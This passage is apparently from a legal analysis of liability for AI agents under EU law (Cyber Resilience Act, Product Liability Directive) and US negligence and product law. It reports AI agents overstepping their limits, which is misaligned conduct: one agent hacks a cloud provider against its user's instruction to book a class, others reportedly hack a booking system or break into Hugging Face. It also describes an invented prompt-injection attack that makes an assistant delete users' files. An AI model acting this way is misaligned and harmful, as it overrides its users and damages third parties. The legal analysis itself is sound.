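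The Act places no duties on contributors to software they do not control, or on individuals who publish free software without monetising it. They can voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents through the same platform without taking on new obligations. A deployer that notices a suspicious package can also report it this way.

### The missing security attestations

If 500 manufacturers use the same free package, each has to do its own checks, and many may send the maintainer the same questions. Article 25 of the Act lets the Commission create voluntary programmes for attesting to the security of free and open-source software, so that manufacturers could rely on one assessment for at least part of their due diligence. Under Recital 21, a manufacturer, a user or a public authority could start or pay for the assessment, so the developers would not have to.

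According to Fermigier, no such attestation programme existed as of 13 September 2026. The EU had also not yet published any harmonised standards for the Act, which manufacturers could follow to show that they comply. It is therefore still unsettled who would issue an attestation, what it would cover, how much other checking it would replace and whether it would remain valid after the package's next release. Some packages publish new versions every week, so an attestation of one version's code could be out of date within a week.

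For agents, it would be more useful to attest to how a project publishes its releases, including whether its maintainers use two-factor login, than to attest to a review of its code. That information also stays valid for longer. Funding may be a harder problem. Attestation programmes are voluntary, so each manufacturer has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Can one company be both steward and manufacturer?

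Many companies publish a free edition of their software and sell a better one. The language versions of the Act differ, so it is uncertain whether such a company can be the steward of the free edition.

The English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, published by OSADL, an association of industrial users of open-source software, takes this to mean that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer. On that reading, a company that sold any digital product could not be a steward, even of a different product. All 24 language versions have equal legal force, and the French text has "autre que le fabricant" ("other than *the* manufacturer"). Fermigier reads this as referring only to the product in question, so a company could sell one program and be the steward of another, but could not have both roles for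 the same program.

The July guidance goes further than either text by allowing a company to be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same software. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission had taken a similar approach in the March draft.

The Commission's position is easier to defend than it first appears. When language versions conflict, the Court of Justice normally looks at the purpose and structure of the law. Recital 19 expressly includes organisations that publish free software "in a business context" among possible stewards, and the strict English reading would exclude most of them. The French text is a more serious obstacle, but the guidance treats variants of a program with different components or functions as distinct products. If the two editions qualify, the company can be the manufacturer of one and the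 steward of the other without contradicting the French definition. This argument is weakest when the editions are almost identical, as they are in the guidance's description of a community edition.

If the Court disagreed with the Commission, the free edition might have no steward. Or the Court might find that the free edition is commercial. The company would then owe a manufacturer's full duties for it, and some companies would probably stop publishing free editions. The guidance avoids both results, but users of the free edition could get fixes later than paying customers, because a manufacturer has to fix vulnerabilities while a steward needs a policy for handling them. The EU could settle this by amending the definition, and should do so before the stewards' duties begin in December 2027.

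### Four agent projects

The first example is a package with a single maintainer, such as the document reader in the invented case. The maintainer publishes and controls the package but does not monetise it and is not a legal person, so the Act imposes no duties on them. Charging for the package would make the maintainer a manufacturer. If they set up a company or association to run the project and kept the package free, that organisation could become a steward.

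A company, BerriAI, controls LiteLLM's releases. It publishes most of the code under the MIT License and sells an enterprise edition with additional features. If customers install the enterprise edition themselves, BerriAI is its manufacturer. Under the July guidance, BerriAI is probably the steward of the free edition, which works without the paid one. On OSADL's reading, however, BerriAI could not be a steward at all.

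If the LiteLLM attack happened again in 2028, BerriAI would have to report it as a steward, because the attackers got in through the project's build system, and also as a manufacturer if the malicious code reached the enterprise edition. The report might come too late to stop the attack, since in March 2026 the registry quarantined the malicious releases long before a 24-hour deadline would have passed. An early warning would mainly help companies that had already installed them.

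At the end of 2025, the company behind OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, offered a free edition under the MIT License, a hosted service and an enterprise edition for customers to run on their own systems. Anyone could read the enterprise edition's source code, but it isn't open source in the Act's sense because using it for more than a month required a paid licence. Selling it makes the company a manufacturer in any case. The hosted service is outside the Act as long as customers reach it only through a browser. The company is probably the steward of the free edition, which works with models from various suppliers and so doesn't exist only to sell the hosted service.

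The last project is the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic created it and in December 2025 donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded. The protocol is a written specification, and the Act defines software as computer code, so the specification is probably not a product. The free software libraries that implement it are code, and companies build them into commercial agents. The foundation provides lasting support for these libraries, so it is likely their steward.

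The steward's identity is less clear. If the Agentic AI Foundation has no legal personality, the steward's duties would have to fall on the Linux Foundation or another legal entity that holds the project. The steward's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would also depend on how far it takes part in developing the libraries, beyond governing the project. Engineers do not take on duties merely because their employers pay them to work on the libraries. But a company that includes one of the libraries in a product it sells, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, is responsible for that product as its manufacturer.

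### The file assistant as a product

Suppose the office-software firm in the invented case runs the assistant on its own servers and customers use it through a browser. The assistant is then a service, so the firm is not a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, although NIS2 may apply to it. The model maker is not a manufacturer either, because its hosted model is also a service, and neither is the volunteer, because the package is not commercial. The harness builder is the only manufacturer, because it sold the firm software to install.

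Suppose also that the builder first sold this version after 11 December 2027, so the full requirements apply. Three of the four checks in Recital 34 would not have caught the malicious release. The package had no CE mark because it was never commercial. It may have had an excellent update history, and a vulnerability database would not yet have listed such a new release. Only additional tests, or a delay before installation, would have helped.

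A regulator would have a good case against a builder whose harness automatically installs whatever the package's account publishes next. The builder could argue that it did its due diligence when it chose the package, since the recital refers to the design and development phase, but automatic installation makes that earlier check almost worthless. The duties to handle vulnerabilities also cover every component throughout the support period, and the product must protect its programs against unauthorised changes.

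It is less clear whether the default setting that let the assistant delete files without asking met the Act's requirement for secure defaults. The builder could argue that a confirmation prompt protects users against an agent's mistakes and is not a security measure. That distinction is hard to maintain here because an attacker exploited the missing prompt to destroy data.

Suppose the firm tells the builder about the attack, and the builder confirms it by 10:00 on Monday 17 January 2028. Malicious code has entered the product, so this is a severe incident. The early warning is due by 10:00 on 18 January and the fuller notification by 10:00 on 20 January. If the builder sends the notification on 20 January, its final report is due by 20 February. The builder must also inform the other companies that use its harness. This may be the most useful step, because their copies have probably installed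 the same release.

The firm's failure to act on its own warning does not breach the Act, because the firm is not a manufacturer. That could change if the assistant were a feature of an office program that customers install on their computers. The firm would then be the manufacturer of that program, and the assistant would probably be part of it as remote processing. The firm would have had to assess the warning promptly, and it could hardly claim that it was unaware of the attack just because its staff had ignored the alert.

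The builder should tell the volunteer too, but not through an address linked to the stolen account, because the attacker might read the message. The volunteer has no duty under the Act to reply, withdraw the release or turn on two-factor login.

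## Establishing liability under the EU Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act do not compensate a person whose files an agent has deleted. In the EU, that person can seek compensation under the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, though a court can sometimes presume the defect or the causal link.

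### When and where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products that a company first supplies or puts into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products. An agent released in 2025 could still come under the new rules, because the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the modification was a software update.

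Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, reported that three countries had finished by late summer. Hungary had rewritten the product liability rules in its Civil Code, Croatia had amended its Civil Obligations Act, and Lithuania had passed an implementing act. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

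Claimants are worse off in a country that is late to write the directive into national law, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. Courts there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim who loses out may have a claim against the state instead.

Member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. They keep some freedom, for example over defences and compensation for distress.

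### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, has a right to compensation. An insurer that has paid the victim can take over the claim, and a consumer organisation can sue on behalf of many victims. Article 6 also limits the types of damage, with these results for harms that an agent might cause:

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
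| Physical injury, or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a camera that its owner uses for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Deletion of family photographs | Yes |
| Deletion of a file that its owner uses for both work and private life | No |
| Deletion of a company's customer records | No |
| Publication of somebody's private messages | Not by itself |
| A payment to the wrong person | No |

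The Directive treats the camera and the file differently because EU legislators feared too many lawsuits over data. If the owner can restore the deleted private photographs from a backup for free, there is no material loss to compensate. Otherwise, compensation includes the cost of recovering them. National law determines whether the owner is also compensated for the distress of losing them.

Recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking it. Someone whose messages an agent has published may have a claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

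For agents, the most important exclusion is probably pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. An agent causes this kind of loss when it buys the wrong shares or pays the wrong supplier. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and the directive does not change that.

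None of the real incidents described earlier would clearly lead to a claim under the directive. Replit's agent deleted business records, the lawsuits against Mercor concern leaked data, and Hugging Face is a company. The directive is more likely to help people whose personal agents delete private files or control physical devices.

The new rules help people with small losses. Januschewsky notes that Austrian victims will no longer have to bear the first 500 euros of property damage. Under the old rule, each of the 400 consumers in the file assistant case would have received nothing, even if the files counted as property, because each lost exactly 500 euros. The new directive also forbids national ceilings on a manufacturer's liability.

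### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the general public is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular user believed. Relevant circumstances include how the manufacturer presented the product, how people will foreseeably use or misuse it, what other products they will foreseeably connect to it, and which cybersecurity requirements apply.

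Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that nobody programmed its agent to delete the files. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that "the assistant can make mistakes" would be a weak defence for software that deletes private files without asking.

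It is harder to say whether sometimes obeying instructions hidden in documents makes a model defective. In the invented case, the model obeyed them in 80 of 100 test runs. If most comparable models nearly always refused, a court could well decide that the public is entitled to expect better. But a better product does not prove a defect on its own, and if every model has this weakness to some degree, it is unclear how much resistance the public is entitled to expect. A defect in the harness is easier to prove, because people can reasonably expect software that handles their files to ask before deleting them. Claimants need only one defect that caused their loss, so they would be wise to start with the harness.

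A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule comes from a 2015 case about pacemakers, but it suits software well because every copy of a version is identical. Claimants harmed by an agent would have to show that it had the same model, permissions and harness version as the one proven defective.

### Missing security updates

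Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is due to software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control while it can still supply updates, directly or through someone else.

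Suppose researchers discover in March that a certain kind of document can make an agent delete files. The harness builder could fix this but does nothing, and a consumer loses files in June. The builder cannot defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the flaw when it sold the software. It would have a much better defence if it had released a fix that the consumer neglected to install. A company that runs the agent on its own servers rarely has that defence, because it installs the updates itself.

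The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, although the Cyber Resilience Act does for products within its scope. Liability after that Act's support period ends is unclear. A builder that has stopped issuing updates can usually still produce one, so on a literal reading the software remains within its control. The builder could argue that users are not entitled to expect the same safety from a product it has publicly retired. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product first reached the market, unless the victim has already sued. Ordinary updates do not restart this period. Victims must also sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

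### Whom the victim can sue

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and a company that puts its own name on a product made by others counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is jointly and severally liable with the product's manufacturer.

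A hosted model can be a component because the directive's definition includes any "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and an agent can do little without its model. Software is also a product whether customers install it or use it through a browser. The office-software firm is therefore a manufacturer under this directive, even though it is not one under the Cyber Resilience Act, since it runs the assistant on its own servers.

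Users often connect tools of their own choice to an agent. Under Recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to such a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands, so the harness builder would not automatically be liable for a defective calendar tool that a user added. But the harness could be defective if it handled foreseeable output from such tools unsafely. The toolmaker could also be liable if the tool is a product.

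Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. A consultancy might buy a harness, remove the requirement for approval before deletions, and sell the result to households. It would be liable for deletions that the approval requirement would have prevented, but could escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part it had not affected. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition also applies here, so a regulator's decision about a modified agent could strongly influence a later claim for compensation.

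When a model maker is based outside the EU, as many are, victims can also sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign makers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who would probably count as an authorised representative here. Makers of exempt open models do not have to appoint one, so their victims may have one fewer defendant to sue. If a victim cannot identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

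### Free components and small suppliers

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The test for commercial activity in Recital 14 is much like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act. Charging a price counts, as do most demands for personal data, but publishing software in an open repository does not count by itself.

The recital does not mention paid support. A maintainer who sells optional support could cite the Commission's lenient guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, but a court would not have to follow it. Maintainers also risk more under the Product Liability Directive than under the AI Act. A maintainer covered by the Directive could owe consumers their entire loss without having been careless, and the licence's "as is" clause would not help, because nobody can exclude this liability by contract.

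A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the software's author is not, because the author never placed it on the market. Although the manufacturer has to pay for somebody else's mistake, it chose the package and can include the cost of insurance in its price, which a volunteer with no sales cannot do. Exempting the manufacturer as well would encourage companies to use free components to avoid liability.

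The exclusion protects volunteers only from claims under this directive. National law on carelessness still applies to them.

Small companies that sell software components get more limited protection. Under Article 12, a manufacturer that builds in such a component has no recourse against the company that made it if two conditions are met:

- The component's maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of at most 10 million euros, counting linked and partner companies.
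- The manufacturer agreed in the contract to waive recourse.

Suppose a harness builder buys a document reader from a two-person company and agrees to waive its right of recourse against that company. If the reader is defective and the builder compensates consumers, the builder cannot recover the money from the company. The consumers can still sue the company directly, since they never agreed to the waiver. The company would then have to pay them first and seek recourse from the builder. The company also gets no protection if the builder refuses to sign the waiver.

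### Getting evidence and proving the defect

People harmed by an AI agent rarely have its logs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may see a document. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. This is a large change in countries where parties traditionally disclose little. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government acknowledges that the duty goes beyond Belgium's existing rules.

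Disclosure covers only what the defendant has. If the office-software firm is the only defendant, it cannot hand over records that exist only on the model maker's servers, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. This is a good reason to sue the model maker too, if there is a plausible case against it. Article 9 also does not require companies to keep logs. But if another law requires a product to be able to log its operation, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, the court presumes a defect when the product lacks that ability.

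Article 10 provides several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
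| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is the most useful for claims about AI models. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of complexity and does not require claimants to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove. They must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. Without the log, an unexplained deletion shortly after a user opened a strange document might not be enough to show this.

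Countries may apply this presumption differently. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith, and the courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

A company that breaches the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can be fined, and under the presumptions the breach can also help consumers prove that the product was defective. If the company has many customers, their claims could cost it more than the fine.

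### Defences, and why the attacker does not excuse the manufacturer

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The defence would not work for vulnerability to hidden instructions in documents, because researchers have written about prompt injection for years. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

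The maker of a component has another defence if the finished product was defective because of its own design or because of instructions from its manufacturer. In the file assistant case, this is the best argument for the model maker, which can say that models are known to make mistakes and that the danger came from a product that let a model delete files without approval.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that it did not place the product on the market. Recital 49 mentions products that another person causes to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A company that sells a package could argue that a malicious release, published by an attacker with a stolen password, was never its product. That argument seems plausible, but no court has yet applied the new directive. Claimants can avoid the problem by arguing instead that the harness was unsafe because,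 even before the attack, it installed any new release without checking it.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when both a defect and a third party's act caused the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of an attacker exploiting a security vulnerability. The rule makes sense because resisting attacks is part of what makes software safe, and victims can seldom find the attacker or collect money from them. The manufacturer is not liable if the product was as secure as the public was entitled to expect, because the product was then not defective.

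The victim's own fault can reduce the compensation, for example if the victim carelessly ignored a security update. A manufacturer might argue that failing to back up important files is also the victim's fault. The directive does not settle this, but the argument is weak if the manufacturer advertised the agent as a safe way to tidy up a folder.

### The 400 consumers and the business customer

Assume that the consumers live in a country that has transposed the directive, and that all parts of the file assistant reached the market after 8 December 2026. The 400 consumers' losses qualify for compensation because the consumers are natural persons, the lost files were private, and recovering or replacing them cost each consumer 500 euros. The attacker also obtained copies of the files, but any compensation for that would have to come under data protection law.

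The consumers can sue the office-software firm, whose name is on the assistant. They can argue that the assistant was defective because its harness installed unchecked packages and deleted files without asking, and they do not need to prove that the firm's staff carelessly ignored the warning. If they show that the harness broke the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the court will presume that the harness was defective, and the firm is liable for it as a component of the assistant. They can then use the log and the replay tests to link the defect to the deletions.

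The harness builder is liable as the maker of the defective component. It can hardly argue that the design of the finished product caused the defect, since the dangerous settings were its own defaults. The case against the model maker is weaker, because the consumers would have to prove that its model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The volunteer is not liable under the directive. The firm and the harness builder would each be liable to the consumers for the full 200,000 euros, although the consumers can collect it only once.

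Few people would sue over 500 euros. If an expert's replay tests cost 40,000 euros, that would be 80 times one consumer's loss but only a fifth of the consumers' combined loss of 200,000 euros. A joint action through a consumer organisation is therefore the realistic way to bring these claims.

The business customer lost 800,000 euros, four times as much as all the consumers together, but it has no claim under the directive because it is a company and used the data for professional purposes. Professional use alone would also rule out a claim by a self-employed accountant who lost client files. The business customer has to rely on its contract with the firm or prove that somebody was careless.

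### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier to prove. The proposal included a rebuttable presumption of causation and would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* notes that businesses as well as consumers would have gained rights. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would abandon the proposal and gave formal notice on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

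The EU therefore has no common rules to help claimants prove fault when an AI agent deletes a company's records, treats a job applicant unfairly or sends a customer's money to the wrong account. These claimants depend on other EU laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, or on national rules that differ from country to country.

The Commission said it withdrew the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen also argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states. Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The committee's concern about timing was reasonable, because no court had yet applied the new Product Liability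 Directive, and experience with it might show which gaps matter most.

The argument about fragmentation is less convincing, because without the directive claimants still face different national rules on fault. It is an argument for a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. In September 2024, a study for Parliament had recommended one that would cover software in general as well as AI. Critics also suspected that the Commission had given in to political pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised the EU's approach to AI at a summit in Paris, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

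The proposal would have given the business customer only limited help. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, and the file assistant is not one. The customer might have benefited from the presumption of causation but would normally still have had to prove fault.

Members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring AI liability rules back, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers, and now also covers defective software that destroys a consumer's files. A new proposal would also give businesses and people with purely financial losses access to the evidence they need, whether or not the AI system is high-risk.

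## Establishing liability under negligence and US law

The business customer in the file assistant case has a contract only with the office-software firm. In common-law countries, it would have to sue in negligence to recover its 800,000 euros from anyone else. American claimants can sometimes also rely on strict liability for defective products, though US courts disagree about when software is a product.

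### The elements of negligence

A claimant has to prove every element of negligence against each defendant separately, so a strong case against the deployer may not help against the model maker.

The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care. IMDA explains that Singapore's courts consider whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two sides was close enough ("proximity"), and whether policy reasons count against a duty, such as contracts that already divide the risk. Florida's courts look mainly at whether the defendant created a foreseeable risk to others and could control it. On either approach, a deployer will normally owe a duty to its own customers. Proximity is harder to prove against the harness builder and the model maker, who usually have no dealings with those customers, and harder still against a volunteer maintainer, who is even more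 distant from them.

The defendant must also have breached the duty by taking less than reasonable care. IMDA's working group disagreed about how much care to expect from model makers. Some members would make them responsible only for general risks, such as data leaks and hostile prompts, because nobody can anticipate every use of a model, and would leave the risks of each particular use to deployers. Others thought model makers should do more because they have the most control over the model. The disagreement hardly matters for the file assistant, because both views expect model makers to address general risks, which include instructions hidden in documents.

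Finally, the breach must have caused the loss, the loss must be of a foreseeable type, and the claimant must prove its amount. An attacker's crime does not necessarily break the causal link, because a defendant that omitted a precaution meant to keep attackers out can hardly argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the 1947 US case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge whose attendant had been ashore for 21 hours broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if B < P × L. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible because someone should have been aboard during working hours.

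Suppose checking package updates would cost the harness builder 2,000 euros a year, and that without the checks there is a 1% chance each year of an attack causing a loss of 1,000,000 euros. The expected yearly loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 euros, five times the cost of the checks, so omitting them is careless. The builder would have a defence under the formula only if the yearly chance of an attack were below 0.2%.

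That calculation assumes the checks would catch every malicious release. If they caught 70%, they would prevent an expected loss of 7,000 euros and still be worth the money. If they caught only 15%, they would prevent 1,500 euros, and the builder could reasonably do without them.

A claimant should look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked. If a thorough check cost 2,000 euros per release and the harness installed 50 releases a year, checking would cost 100,000 euros a year, far more than the expected loss. But the builder could instead wait three days before installing each release. This would cost almost nothing, though it would delay security fixes.

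The formula also helps to assess the deployer's excuse that most warnings are false alarms. Suppose investigating a warning takes 100 euros' worth of staff time, and one warning in 500 is real. Ignoring a warning then has an expected cost of 1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 euros. The excuse would work only if fewer than one warning in 10,000 were real. If switching the assistant off cost 5,000 euros in lost business per warning, the firm could reasonably leave it on while staff investigated, but could not reasonably ignore the warning.

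The costs and benefits of the model maker's precautions are much harder to estimate. Training a model to resist hidden instructions might cost millions, but it would protect every product that uses the model, and the losses it prevented would depend on the permissions other companies gave their agents. A claimant would probably do better to identify a cheaper precaution that the model maker failed to take, such as warning customers about a weakness its own tests had found.

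Courts seldom have figures like these, so they usually weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it without calculating. They judge the risk by what the defendant should have known beforehand. Common industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court found tugboats unfit for their voyage because they lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply radios. A harness builder therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors also install updates without checking them.

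### The assistant that broke in to book a class

IMDA's working group tested negligence law on a harder case, in which nobody had obviously been careless. Company Y offers a personal assistant that can use a web browser. Y warns users in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions, and makes users responsible for those actions. Alice, a user, gives the agent access to a document that contains her personal and credit card details and is stored by a cloud provider, Z. She tells the agent in her prompt to ask before it makes purchases, opens sensitive data she has not already authorised, or does anything else with a high impact.

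Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data, despite Z's industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and costs Z money. It also exposes other people's documents, and some of those people become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had classed the break-in as a high-impact action that required Alice's permission, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

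Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a similar case, in which an Australian user asked an agent to book a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else.

#### Who was careless?

The group generally agreed that each party could foresee that its carelessness might harm Z and the others, but doubted that the relationship was close enough for a duty of care. If Company Y owes a duty to everyone whose computer its agent might reach, it owes one to practically the whole world. However, companies intend to sell agents on a large scale and people expect them to keep fixing security flaws, so they arguably owe a duty to more than their own customers.

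On breach, the group considered what each party could control:

- The model maker could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could disclose how often it fails to ask for confirmation.
- The supplier of the browser tool had a weaker connection to the harm. The tool worked correctly, so the question was whether it should also have blocked certain actions, such as visits to a website known to be harmful.
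- Company Y could test the whole agent, add approval steps and disclose the remaining risks.
- Alice had to act like a reasonable non-technical user. She had already told the agent to ask first, and watching it constantly would be a heavy burden.

Company Y looks the most exposed to liability of the four, because it could have built approval into the software, while Alice's instruction was only text in a prompt. Y's disclaimer might limit its duty to Alice. Poor security at Z could reduce Z's compensation and make Z liable to the people whose documents leaked.

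#### Problems of proof

The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Company Y's design and Alice's prompt. An outsider would need confidential code to separate their effects, and code alone would not be enough. Nobody can say how many examples are needed to train a model "properly", so it is hard to prove that a model maker used too few. Some members of the group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what had gone wrong. Others replied that courts already deal with difficult evidence and can divide fault between several parties.

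If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, the agent identified Alice's instruction and overrode it, so a better prompt from her would have made no difference. But such reasoning may omit or misdescribe steps, so a court should not treat it as conclusive.

Claims that depend on what a defendant knew are also harder to prove when an agent causes the harm. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch led one company's trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the Singapore court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, while the dissenting judge asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen the price as a mistake. The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent, which may do things its programmer never considered. This is less of an obstacle in negligence, where the defendant need not have known of the risk if they ought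 to have known of it.

#### Problems of foreseeability

A claimant must show that the type of harm was foreseeable, but normally not that anyone could have predicted how it would happen. The group gave the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that the agent might lose people's money, so it can still be liable. This greatly weakens the argument against liability that agents are unpredictable.

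A company that sells an assistant for restaurant bookings may not foresee that the assistant will break into a cloud provider, and the group thought a court could see this as an abnormal escalation. Some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so companies should anticipate such behavior. But foreseeability has to apply to a definite type of harm, or it would not limit liability at all.

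Foreseeability also changes with time. The group finished its discussions in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A company that gives an agent broad access today would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

The agent might still have hacked Z even if every party had taken reasonable care. In that case, Z and the people whose documents leaked would bear their own losses under negligence law. The group considered strict liability as one way to avoid this result, but disagreed about whether it suited agents.

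### When US courts treat software as a product

To win under strict liability, American claimants must show that what harmed them was legally a "product" and that it was defective. Most states' rules derive from the *Restatements of Torts*, summaries of US law that judges often adopt. The second Restatement lists examples of products such as cars, water heaters and chairs. The third defines a product as tangible property, and includes other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar way.

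*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an important AI ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, reviews how courts have applied these definitions to software. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, so a crime copied from a video game does not make the game defective. They have split over online platforms. A California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state compared particular functions of social media platforms to physical goods. A Florida court treated Lyft's driver app, which had allegedly distracted a driver, as a product because the complaint concerned the app's design and not the information in it.

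This distinction between design and expressed ideas favours people whom agents have harmed. A setting that lets an agent delete files without asking is a design choice, and the deletion causes the damage, not any idea the agent expressed. A customer of a hosted agent may still have to overcome the argument that it bought a service rather than a product.

#### The component-supplier rule

A company that makes only part of a product is liable under this rule in two situations:

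- The part was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The company substantially participated in building the part into the product, this integration made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

A company is not liable merely for selling a sound part that somebody else uses badly. One court found that designing seats together with a carmaker did not by itself make the seat manufacturer a substantial participant in integrating them into the car. A company also does not become a component supplier just because another company copies technology it has made public.

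The rule gives a model maker a good defence if it sells the same access to everyone and a customer connects the model to a recklessly designed harness. The defence weakens if the model maker's engineers help choose the tools and permissions. The rule does little to protect the harness builder in the file assistant case, because the dangerous settings were in the builder's own component.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

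Character.AI is an app on which users talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had used the app heavily before he died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia later sued the app's maker, the company's founders and Google. On 21 May 2025 the court ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a US court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the court decided which claims could proceed without determining whether the allegations were true.

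The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The design claims included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' imitation of human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. It also allowed a negligence claim, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as free speech, but the court was not prepared to decide at that stage that the output was speech.

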